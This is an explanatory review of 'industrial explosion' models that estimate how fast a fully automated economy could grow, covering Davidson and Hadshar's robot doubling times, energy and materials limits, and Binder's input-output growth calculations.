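# Industrial explosion models and their extension to space resources

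## What the models measure and how far Earth's economy is from the Sun's output

An industrial explosion is rapid, compounding growth of physical production that begins once machines replace human labour in making more machines. Robots would build the factories, mines and power plants needed to make more robots, and each round would start from a larger base. Much of the wider debate about advanced AI's effect on the economy concerns the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The industrial explosion concerns steel, electricity and machine tools, which take much longer to make than copies of a program. Several writers on AI strategy estimate that a fully automated economy would at first double about once a year, and some project that growth would continue past the planet's limits and into space.

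The literature is small and mostly recent. Tom Davidson reviewed growth theory in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu weighed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, for the research group Epoch AI, and Carl Shulman set out a more radical picture. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, published two works in 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, wrote a technical series, *The AI industrial explosion*, in 2026 and summarized the case that August in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American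 and Chinese governments agree to hold AI back.

### Why the supply of workers limits growth

An economy can turn its output into machines, buildings and tools, but not into workers, at least on the timescales that matter to investors. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a primer from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that doubling the size of a factory without adding staff will not double its output. Doubling the staff as well roughly doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

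Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula for it:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L the number of workers, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A the level of technology. The exponents add up to one, so doubling L and K together doubles Y. Doubling K alone multiplies Y by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The next 23% increase requires twice as much additional capital as the last, while wear and tear rises in proportion to K. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops unless the workforce or the technology improves. The United States is already partway to that point. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces old equipment, and additional factories would stand empty because there aren't enough workers to staff them.

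If L instead consists of robots and computers, labour becomes "accumulable", meaning that investment can increase its stock. A doubling of output can then pay for a doubling of both L and K, which doubles output again. With technology held fixed, growth settles at a constant rate instead of fading as it did before. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this rate exceeds 30% a year if c is no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that replaces one worker and s is the share of output the economy saves. They put c at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough, which is in line with historical rates in Western countries.

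That result depends heavily on the brain estimate, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the cost were ten times as high, then by the same formula the economy would have to save everything it makes. The $15,000 also covers only computing, not a robot body.

Labour has grown with output before. In Davidson's account, over most of the last 10,000 years more output supported more people, who produced more output, and growth accelerated. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, when population stopped rising in line with the economy. Manufactured workers would restore it, and they would be ready to work sooner than people, who take eighteen years to grow up.

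Explosive growth in these models depends on machines replacing people rather than making them more productive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states this condition in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Capital accumulation alone can sustain growth if the elasticity is above one, but if it is below one, technology must also keep making labour more productive. Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to individual tasks and find that the tasks people still do act as "weak links" that limit output. In their model, whose numbers they call very preliminary, faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

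Binder argues that if one task in 20 resists automation, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, and it limits growth to a little over four doublings. Binder expects AI developers to have automated the last tasks before that limit is reached. If they haven't, growth would slow after a large one-off expansion.

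Financing is a separate condition for growth. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when the income that machines earn yields enough saving to pay for the next round of machines. An economy that could reproduce its capital in a year will not do so if the owners of that capital spend the proceeds on something else.

### Full automation, self-replicating industry and doubling time

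Full automation is the state in which machines do all the physical and cognitive work needed to produce more machines. Binder notes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast the machine economy can grow, because none of them is needed to build an excavator. In this literature, full automation is usually expected to come through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such a system could also operate robots, since remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a stricter concept, "transformative AI", in which unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people.

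A self-replicating industry is a set of factories, mines, power plants and robots that together can build another such set. Davidson and Hadshar have this whole set in mind when they discuss "self-replicating robots", and they think a single machine that copies itself is unlikely. Much of the equipment would look nothing like a human body. Some machines would make parts for others and only the whole set would reproduce, so a chip plant need not make excavators if another plant in the set does.

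The doubling time is the time in which a quantity doubles. For a quantity that grows at a continuous rate g per year,

doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / g

so a growth rate of 0.69 a year is a doubling each year. One of the rates in *The AI industrial explosion*, 0.59 a year, gives a doubling time of 1.2 years.

A continuous growth rate g is related to the annual percentage increase r that newspapers report by g = ln(1 + r). An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year is therefore 100% larger after a year. One that grows 3% a year has a g of about 0.03 and doubles in 23 years. At 30% a year, the threshold for "explosive growth" in Davidson and in Erdil and Besiroglu, g is 0.26 and the doubling time is 2.6 years. Explosive growth in this sense can be much slower than the industrial explosion that Binder or Davidson and Hadshar describe.

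### Robots, physical output and GDP

The models measure different things. Davidson and Hadshar count robots and other "physical actuators", machines that move and handle matter. This count starts so low that it can double many times while the wider economy hardly changes. They estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had ever been made as of 2025. Ten doublings would bring that to about 100 million, close to the number of cars the world builds in a year.

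Binder measures physical output across all the industries of the machine economy. The underlying tables are in dollars but are detailed enough to track tons of steel and kilowatt-hours fairly closely. MacAskill and Moorhouse also measure physical output, meaning manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, and explicitly exclude GDP and stock prices. Models in the economists' tradition use gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu define output as statistical agencies would measure it, including new products, and AI 2040's economic model also uses world GDP. The term "industrial explosion" is not always limited to physical output; 80,000 Hours applies it to Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% growth in total goods and services.

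Physical output and GDP can grow at different rates because GDP weights goods and services by price. As machines make more goods, the prices of those goods fall, and a sector with falling prices can shrink as a share of the economy even while it produces more. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of farming, which accounts for less than 1% of US GDP after huge gains in productivity. Sectors that improve slowly, such as personal services, take up a growing share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. New kinds of product add to the problem because statisticians have no earlier price to compare them with.

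Measured GDP can grow much more slowly than physical production. Suppose people keep spending a fifth of their money on manufactured goods, the quantity of those goods doubles every year, and nothing else in the economy changes. Doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of 0.69. If statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending, measured GDP grows at a fifth of that rate, or 0.14, which is about 15% a year and half the 30% threshold for explosive growth. An economy that reinvested most of its output would spend far more than a fifth on machines and buildings, so the true gap would probably be smaller. Still, a forecast of modest GDP growth does not by itself contradict a forecast that steel or robot production will double every year.

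Over the past 75 years, world GDP grew 14-fold while energy demand rose only six-fold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). On average, GDP doubled every 20 years and energy demand every 29.

### The scale of powers

Power is the most convenient of these measures for comparing Earth with the solar system, because a watt is the same everywhere, while prices have no obvious meaning for an industry orbiting the Sun. Power is only a proxy for production, since an economy may learn to make more with each watt, but we can use it to calculate how much room physical limits leave for growth.

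The comparison with the Sun's output starts from world energy supply, which passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules and a year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this is an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or roughly 2 × 10¹³.

Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun at Earth's distance, according to the International Astronomical Union's *IAU 2015 Resolution B3 on Recommended Nominal Conversion Constants* (2015). Earth intercepts this light over a disc with a radius of 6,378 kilometres, so it receives 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. Human energy use is about 0.01% of that. Clouds and the surface reflect about 31% of the sunlight back to space, according to BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)*.

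The Sun's total output is 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts, according to the same resolution. Earth is so small and far away that it receives less than one part in two billion of this. Collecting the rest would take a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

The number of doublings between two powers is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio.

| Level | Power in watts | Ratio to the level above | Doublings |
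|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 | about 13 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 billion | about 31 |

Energy use would therefore have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's full output. An error of a factor of ten in either figure would change this count by only 3.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine space-based solar farms that capture 0.1% of the Sun's output and turn a tenth of it into useful work. This is one ten-thousandth of the total, but still about two billion times present energy use, or 31 doublings. Growth on Earth is more limited. They calculate that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times current energy use, which is between six and seven doublings. Thirteen doublings would mean using as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the planet, and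 waste heat would warm Earth unacceptably before then.

If energy use doubled every year, the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's output would take 44 years, and energy use would match the sunlight reaching Earth after the first 13. If it doubled every month, they would take three years and eight months. At the pace of the past 75 years, with energy use doubling every 29 years, they would take nearly 1,300 years. The time required depends far more on the doubling time than on the Sun's exact output or the share of it that collectors could catch.

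This arithmetic is not a forecast, because it holds one growth rate fixed through an expansion of some 20 trillion-fold. It leaves out scarce materials, transport between worlds and a possible decision to stop, as well as technology that would shorten the doublings. The evidence for a one-year doubling comes from factories on Earth, so it bears on the early doublings. The last 31 would take energy use beyond the sunlight that reaches Earth, and nobody has yet run a factory in space whose output could be measured.

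## Davidson and Hadshar: robots that double in a year and later in weeks

*The Industrial Explosion* gives two separate calculations of how quickly the number of robots could double after full automation, then extrapolates to doublings in weeks or days. Forethought published it in May 2025 as a "rough research note", its label for work that it shares for feedback and whose authors are less confident in their methods and conclusions. Davidson did the original thinking, and Hadshar did later thinking and the writing. The long comment thread is almost as useful as the note, because Davidson defended some steps of the argument there and gave up others.

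Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. Cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work because much of it leaves written records to train on and none of it involves moving heavy objects. A developer can also run millions of copies of a trained AI system at once, while a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build its first few million robots. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

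### Three stages, the first of them without robots

In the first stage, AI systems direct human manual workers. The workers wear phones or other sensors so that the AI can watch what they do and advise each of them in real time. The AI also plans the work of whole sites. This stage needs no new hardware, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at cognitive work. Many of the workers would be people whose office jobs AI had taken over.

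The second stage is full automation, in which robots and other machines replace those workers. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small machines have more surface area for their mass, so they can take in material faster. Similarly, small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar don't think the sequence is inevitable, because people could decide to stop at any point. In the comments on Forethought's post, Davidson accepted that development might skip robots and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

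Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They assume that bringing average workers up to the level of the best would double output. A worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker in one study of mostly manual jobs, and 1.9 times as much in a similar study. They assume better management would triple output, because firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. The three gains multiply to 12, which they round to 10.

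The multiplication assumes that output rises in proportion to labour, which requires enough machines and materials for every worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's production formula gives a lower figure if the capital stock stays fixed. A fourfold increase in effective labour then raises output 2.6-fold, and tripling technology as well brings the total increase to about eightfold.

Materials are the tighter limit. A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that steel mills and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-directed staff couldn't get much more out of them, and factories can't make ten times as many goods from the same steel. The commenter thought factories could still raise the value of their output tenfold by switching from cars to robots. The doubling of the manual workforce also looks doubtful worldwide, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Others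 thought the estimate too low. David Manheim objected that it assumes a normal distribution of worker productivity, when a few workers may be many times better than the rest. Davidson told another critic that the estimate fits the United States best and may be too cautious for poorer countries.

This gain happens once, whatever its size. It raises the level of output but doesn't make growth compound, because the number of people to direct stays the same.

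### Two routes to a one-year doubling

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar ask how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology if cheap AI could operate robots as well as people operate their own bodies.

Their preferred estimate divides the value of the physical capital in a factory by the value that the factory adds in a year. (The note's summary table prints this ratio upside down.) A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a second factory in a year. American manufacturing as a whole had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The note prints billions for both figures where it means trillions, which leaves the ratio unchanged:

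5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Strictly, this is a payback time. If all the value added went into new factories that started producing immediately, capital would grow at 2.6 / 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. A one-year lag between paying for a factory and starting it up raises the doubling time to two years, which is therefore a reasonable estimate from the raw data.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure. Large factories often take more than a year to build, but they consider this a small problem because ambitious projects have finished sooner. The ratio also excludes wages, which they put at very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods. Robots would cost less than people, and they expect the gain from running factories around the clock to outweigh any remaining labour cost. They also account for AI running the factories better than people do, which they think might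 cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They arrive at a doubling time of "roughly 1 year or less".

The last adjustment accounts for nearly all of the drop below two years. It comes from the same studies of workers and firms as the tenfold gain, so if AI direction adds little in practice, the answer stays at two years. The allowance for wages is also uncertain. If robots cost as much to run as the workers they replaced, only half of the value added would be left for new capital, and the starting figure would be four years. Running around the clock would recover some of this, but heavy industry already does so. A commenter on Forethought's post, relying on an estimate by an OpenAI model, put light manufacturing at about 100 hours a week, so running all 168 hours would increase output by a factor of 1.7 at most.

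Davidson also acknowledged in the comments that the analysis implicitly assumes all output goes back into production. If people kept consuming four-fifths of output, as Americans do now, doublings would take five times as long, so a one-year doubling would take five years.

Manufacturing data leave out the mines, power plants and railways that factories depend on, and these would have to double too. Binder's later calculation includes them and also gives roughly one doubling a year.

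The other estimate in Forethought's note starts from a thought experiment in which humanoid robots fall from the sky, able to do any physical task a person can. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and that output doubles if AI directs the robot as well as the most productive people work, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, and Davidson and Hadshar assume $100,000. The robot's work covers that cost in 100,000 / 240,000 of a year, or five months.

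They consider this too simple, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which manufacturers spread over perhaps ten years of production. For the number of robots to double in one year, the number of factories must double too, so each new robot has to cover ten times as much of the building cost. With a two-year doubling, each robot would have to cover five times as much, and a robot also earns about five times as much in two years as in five months.

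We can check this by solving for the time T, in years, that a robot takes to earn back its full cost. If the entire $100,000 were factory cost, we would solve 240,000 × T = 100,000 × 10 / T, which gives two years. If factory costs were 30% of the price, which is capital's share in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, T would be about 1.3 years. Both results are consistent with the note's corrected range of one to two years.

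Construction speed supports a similar conclusion. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks, about 50 times faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect building that fast to raise costs greatly, but they expect no significant increase with a two-year doubling time. They then suppose that half of a robot's present cost is human cognitive labour, which AI would supply almost for free, so they halve the doubling time to about a year or less. They give this method less weight than the other.

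The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on round-the-clock work and on large gains from AI direction. Both also assume that demand for robots' work holds up. A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while there is enough equipment for it to use. Today's wages reflect an economy in which each worker has plenty of machinery, so robots that multiplied faster than the machinery would each earn less.

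The note gives two different final answers. The main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", but the supporting appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix also lists reasons to expect the shorter end of its range: people would still be helping to build robots, existing factories could switch to making them, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. Those products drew steel, electricity and workers from a much larger, slowly growing economy. Their growth is therefore much better evidence of how quickly robot numbers could rise in the early years, when car factories can convert, than of how quickly an economy could double everything at once.

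### From cheaper robots to faster growth

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten because of the experience curve, the observed fall in a product's unit cost each time its cumulative production doubles. They found no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries and expressed each as the number of doublings in cumulative production it takes to halve the cost.

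| Industry | Doublings that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, an investment firm) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5 for robots. The only figure for robots themselves comes without its raw data. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy measure cumulative research spending rather than units produced, which partly explains why the chip figure looks so extreme. A commenter on Forethought's post calculated that 0.2 doublings per halving would mean a 97% fall in cost every time production doubled, and put the usual fall for chips at 20 to 30%.

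Davidson and Hadshar then assume that when robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. If costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before, so the total never exceeds five years, however many doublings we add. If costs halve with every doubling, the limit is two years, and if they halve every five doublings, it is just under eight. Output can't become infinite in five years, so the growth rate has to stop rising at some point, and its maximum depends on where that point is.

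The inference from cost to growth holds if everything the machine economy needs gets cheaper together. If all these costs halve, the same output buys twice as much new capital, and the stock grows twice as fast. But suppose robots make up a fifth of the cost of new capital, and factories, power plants and mines make up the rest. Halving only the cost of robots would reduce the total by a tenth and raise the growth rate by 11%. Even free robots would raise it by only a quarter. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge at the end of the note that a type of capital with a worse experience curve could hold back growth if nothing could replace it, but their calculation doesn't include any such capital.

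Delays also weaken the inference. If the economy doubles every year and a machine must be paid for six months before it starts work, the economy is about 30% smaller at the time of payment than when the machine starts. With a fixed delay, this gap widens as growth speeds up. A tenfold fall in all costs would shorten a one-year doubling time to five weeks if there were no delay, but only to a little over three months with a constant six-month delay. Construction would have to get faster as well as cheaper, and an experience curve for cost is not direct evidence that it would.

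Another commenter thought the assumption was too pessimistic because a superintelligence would learn more from each robot than human engineers do, and so would have a steeper curve. Davidson replied in the thread under Forethought's post that learning ten times as much per unit would shift the curve once without changing its slope. If human engineers needed 100 billion robots to reach one-month doublings, a superintelligence would need 10 billion. The commenter also pointed out that costs can stop falling. The price of firewood, for example, probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, until people mechanised logging. Davidson agreed that costs level off as a technology approaches its limits and that research must then find a new approach. The forecast therefore depends on a series of future inventions, which production volume alone doesn't guarantee.

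### How many robots Earth could power

Growth might reach Earth's limits before doublings became very short, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots Earth could support. They assume that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or about 10¹⁶ watts. A humanoid robot as efficient as the human body would need about 100 watts, so Earth could support 10¹⁴ of them, or over 12,000 for each person alive. From a starting point of fewer than 10⁵ humanoid robots, production could grow by nine orders of magnitude, or a factor of a billion.

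If five doublings halve the cost, a 10⁵-fold expansion cuts the doubling time tenfold, and an expansion of nine orders of magnitude shortens a one-year doubling time to a few days. If three doublings halve the cost, the same nine orders of magnitude shorten the doubling time to a few hours, and if one doubling does, to less than a second. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the method gives meaningless results at least at that end of the range.

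The nine orders of magnitude come from counting humanoid robots, which barely exist yet. Steel, electricity and machine tools have been mass-produced for a century or more, and their producers have already been through many of the easy doublings. The same 10¹⁶ watts is only about 500 times what humanity uses now, so reaching it takes about nine doublings, compared with 30 for a billion-fold expansion in robots. If we apply the same experience curves to the whole industrial base, the doubling time falls much less before growth reaches that energy limit.

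| Doublings that halve the cost | Final doubling time, counting humanoid robots | Final doubling time, counting all energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under a second | about 18 hours |
| 3 | about 9 hours | about 6 or 7 weeks |
| 5 | about 6 days | about 3.5 months |

The figure of three is for the whole economy, so it fits the right-hand column better than it fits robots. On that basis, the nine doublings would take a little over four years, and the last would still take more than a month. That is very fast by historical standards, but much slower than the note's median calculation, in which the doubling time falls to hours. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, every figure in the table would triple.

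Another problem is that the 100 watts cover only running a robot, not smelting the metal or operating the factories needed to build it. At 70 kilograms each, 10¹⁴ robots would weigh 7 trillion tonnes, more than six times the 1.1 trillion tonnes that one commenter on Forethought's post gives as the mass of everything humans have built.

### Fruit flies, rats and the fastest possible doubling

Davidson and Hadshar make a separate estimate of the maximum speed from biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build up to complex machines, so Davidson and Hadshar look for the fastest-breeding animals with brains. At 29°C a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, doubling in little more than a day. Fruit flies are weak and can't follow arbitrary instructions,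 so Davidson and Hadshar also consider rats, which double in about six weeks in good conditions. From these cases, they take days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doublings.

In the comments on Forethought's post, a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since a cheetah's speed doesn't limit a vehicle's. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. The true limit is faster if engineers can beat evolution, which they might. The limit could also be slower, because nobody has shown that something that reproduces like a fruit fly could rebuild a modern economy, including the machines that make other machines.

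One commenter proposed using engineered insects instead of robots. A thousand one-milligram insects, doubling in number every two days, would reach the combined mass of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots in about 100 days, then merge into large working bodies by a process like metamorphosis. Davidson answered that metamorphosis changes a single organism and has never combined millions of them, and that larger, more sophisticated organisms consistently take longer to reproduce. Another reader thought that designing such creatures would require a superintelligence so capable that the speed of robot factories would no longer matter.

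A different commenter argued that animals also have an advantage over factories because their food consists of organic compounds that other organisms have already made. By this commenter's rough figures, an animal needs about 1 megajoule to build a kilogram of itself, while industrial equipment needs about 100, mostly because its makers have to extract pure materials from rock. Industrial equipment handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram, so it takes about four months to three years to handle the energy needed to build its own mass. The initial estimate of a year falls within that range, but doublings in days fall far outside it unless the equipment changes a great deal.

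### The energy that solar panels must repay

A related objection is that a self-replicating factory running on sunlight needs energy to make the solar panels for the next factory. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. A commenter on Forethought's post cited a review that puts this at one to four years, depending on the type of panel, and argued that no solar-powered factory could double faster than that. A wind turbine in one Brazilian study needed about half a year. Storage would take additional energy, and it would be needed because aluminium smelters and chip plants can't shut down whenever it's cloudy. Counting storage and the energy for the factory itself, the commenter expected a doubling to take years.

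The limit is slightly looser than the commenter stated. Panels that put all their energy into making more panels grow at a rate of one divided by the payback time, so they double in 0.69 times the payback time. A one-year payback time would allow a doubling in just over eight months. Any payback time above 1.44 years would still rule out a one-year doubling powered by panels alone.

One commenter in the same thread expected fusion to outperform solar if extremely capable AIs were abundant. The commenter added that physics doesn't require a payback time of a year, since duckweed, a small floating plant, also lives on sunlight and doubles within days. The objector mostly agreed but noted that panels are already close to their maximum efficiency. Further gains would have to come from panels that take less energy to make, and at some point these would be too flimsy to survive a windstorm. The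 comparison with duckweed is also limited, as came up elsewhere in the thread, because duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water and doesn't have to refine ore. It shows that sunlight can support very fast growth, but metal and silicon equipment would have to grow in a different way.

Binder quantified the dispute in 2026, in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. With current technology, a power sector built from large solar farms would take about 1.6 years to pay back all the inputs it uses, so the economy could not double in less than 13 months. Binder then designed a minimal solar power system to last one year instead of 25, reasoning that most equipment in a fast-growing economy is young anyway. Its energy payback time is about ten days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. Accounting for supply-chain delays and the energy needed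 to build the factories, Binder put the shortest doubling time at 16 days.

The objection therefore counts against a first doubling in much less than a year, at least for an economy that has stopped using fossil fuels. It doesn't rule out later doublings in weeks, but those would depend on perovskite tandems, a type of layered solar cell that manufacturers have not yet scaled up. The 16 days also apply only to the energy system. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips could slow growth further, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from first principles.

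### Raw materials and the edge of the model

Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials won't limit growth much. Shortages have never capped GDP, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. Davidson and Hadshar also point to the human body as proof that a capable physical worker can be made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. But this example applies more to the third stage than to the second, whose robots would contain steel and copper.

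A commenter on Forethought's post tried to estimate how strongly past growth suggests that resource limits are still far off. The economy has grown by four or five orders of magnitude in 10,000 years, so hitting a limit within the next order of magnitude would be surprising. Hitting one within the next three would be less likely than not, but not especially surprising. The nine orders of magnitude in the robot calculation far exceed this past growth, although total energy use would rise by fewer than three.

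Mines also take a long time to open. Another commenter cited averages of more than a decade for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson replied that the economy could still double every year if a mine took three years to build. Builders would start eight times as many mines as they need now and open them when the economy had grown eightfold. This would occupy a larger share of the robots in the meantime, but Davidson considered it affordable because mines cost much less than other industrial capital. His answer works for construction, but the economy would double ten times during a decade of exploration, so companies would have to prospect for a thousand times present demand. A one-year doubling therefore also requires much faster exploration or a large stock of deposits that companies have already found.

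Davidson and MacAskill discussed the subject again in January 2026 in a Forethought podcast episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?* Its outline includes the case for weekly doubling times and the limits from natural resources. The later stages have new names in the outline, "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing", which fit robots, engineered organisms and very small machines equally well.

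Earth's energy supply limits the growth that Davidson and Hadshar calculate. In a footnote, they write that robot numbers would eventually have to grow more slowly, until expansion beyond Earth provided more matter and energy. They add that the closer the economy is to that limit when the explosion begins, the less time it has to accelerate and the lower its maximum growth rate will be. They give no figures for launches, travel times or factories built from lunar or asteroid material, so their doubling times of days or weeks apply to an industry with air, water, ores and existing suppliers nearby.

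## Damon Binder: the growth rate implied by US input-output tables

Binder's doubling time of about a year comes from the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*. He started from the US government's accounts of what industries buy from each other, whereas Davidson and Hadshar used figures for factories. In his model, he replaced workers with robots and computers, then calculated how fast the resulting system could reproduce itself if all output went into growth. He assumed full automation but no other new technology. On 9 May 2026 he revised the work with more realistic costs for robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

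### What input-output tables record

Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Each column of an input-output table shows how many dollars of each input an industry uses to make a dollar's worth of output, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into smelting aluminium. In 1945 Leontief used the tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used the method to work out how quickly American industry could return to war production.

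The newest detailed input-output tables describe 2017, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis needs years to compile the results. Binder uses 398 sectors from them. Companion tables show the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures. These companion tables cover about $27 trillion of private capital. Binder adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants, because private industry couldn't run without them.

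### The growth equation

In an economy with no consumers and no foreign trade, output has three uses. Industries use up part of it in making other goods, as a carmaker uses steel. Another part replaces worn-out capital, and the rest adds to the capital stock. If every sector grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

which rearranges to

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x lists the annual output of each sector, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. For each dollar of annual output, the matrix A gives the intermediate inputs, D gives the capital that wears out in a year, and B gives the stock of capital that production requires.

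With only one good, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose each unit of annual output uses up 0.5 units of the good, wears out 0.05 units of capital and requires a capital stock of 1.0 unit. That leaves 0.45 units to add to the stock, so

g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.05) / 1.0 = 0.45 a year

and the economy doubles in 0.693 / 0.45, or about 1.5 years.

With several goods, growth also depends on the proportions in which the economy makes them. Suppose an economy makes steel and machines. Making a unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel, and making a machine uses up 0.5. Both industries need one machine for each unit of annual output, and 5% of machines wear out every year. Steel output must then be 0.625 times machine output, or steel will run short or pile up. For every machine built in a year, 1.625 machines are at work (1 making machines and 0.625 making steel), so the stock of machines grows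 at 1 / 1.625 − 0.05, or about 57% a year.

A computer does the same for 398 sectors by solving what mathematicians call a generalized eigenvalue problem. Only certain values of g allow all sectors to grow at the same rate, and only one of those gives a workable mix, in which no sector has negative output. That value is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests everything. The matching mix of industries is called the "von Neumann ray". Both are named after John von Neumann, who worked out the theory.

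The tables are in dollars, but g depends on physical recipes, so the price changes caused by full automation would not affect it. If the price of steel doubled, the entries for steel as an input would double, the entries in the steel industry's own recipe would halve, and g would stay the same. This holds as long as the goods within a sector are similar and all buyers pay about the same price.

In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% in the present American economy. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. In the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*, the move to this mix takes several years, so the one-year doubling applies to an economy that has already made the change.

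### Replacing workers with robots and computers

Binder replaces the human labour in the recipes with machines that do the same work. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time employees earning $70,000 each. The AI that controls the robot and the AI that does office work both run in a data centre. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, a server with eight current AI chips replaces about 130 workers, who each work only 2,000 hours a year. The server costs $425,000, including the building, power supply and cooling.

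The growth rate also depends on how many hours existing equipment runs. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, with every restriction on hours and shifts removed but with normal stops for maintenance. Binder bases one set of results on their answers and another on the assumption that every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. Longer hours increase output from the same equipment, though each tonne of steel still takes as much ore and coal. Construction would gain a lot, since crews now work about 40 hours a week.

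| Assumptions, added one at a time | Emergency: growth per year | Emergency: doubling in years | 168 hours: growth per year | 168 hours: doubling in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| Twice the capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| Lags | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Saving: part of output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 1.2 |

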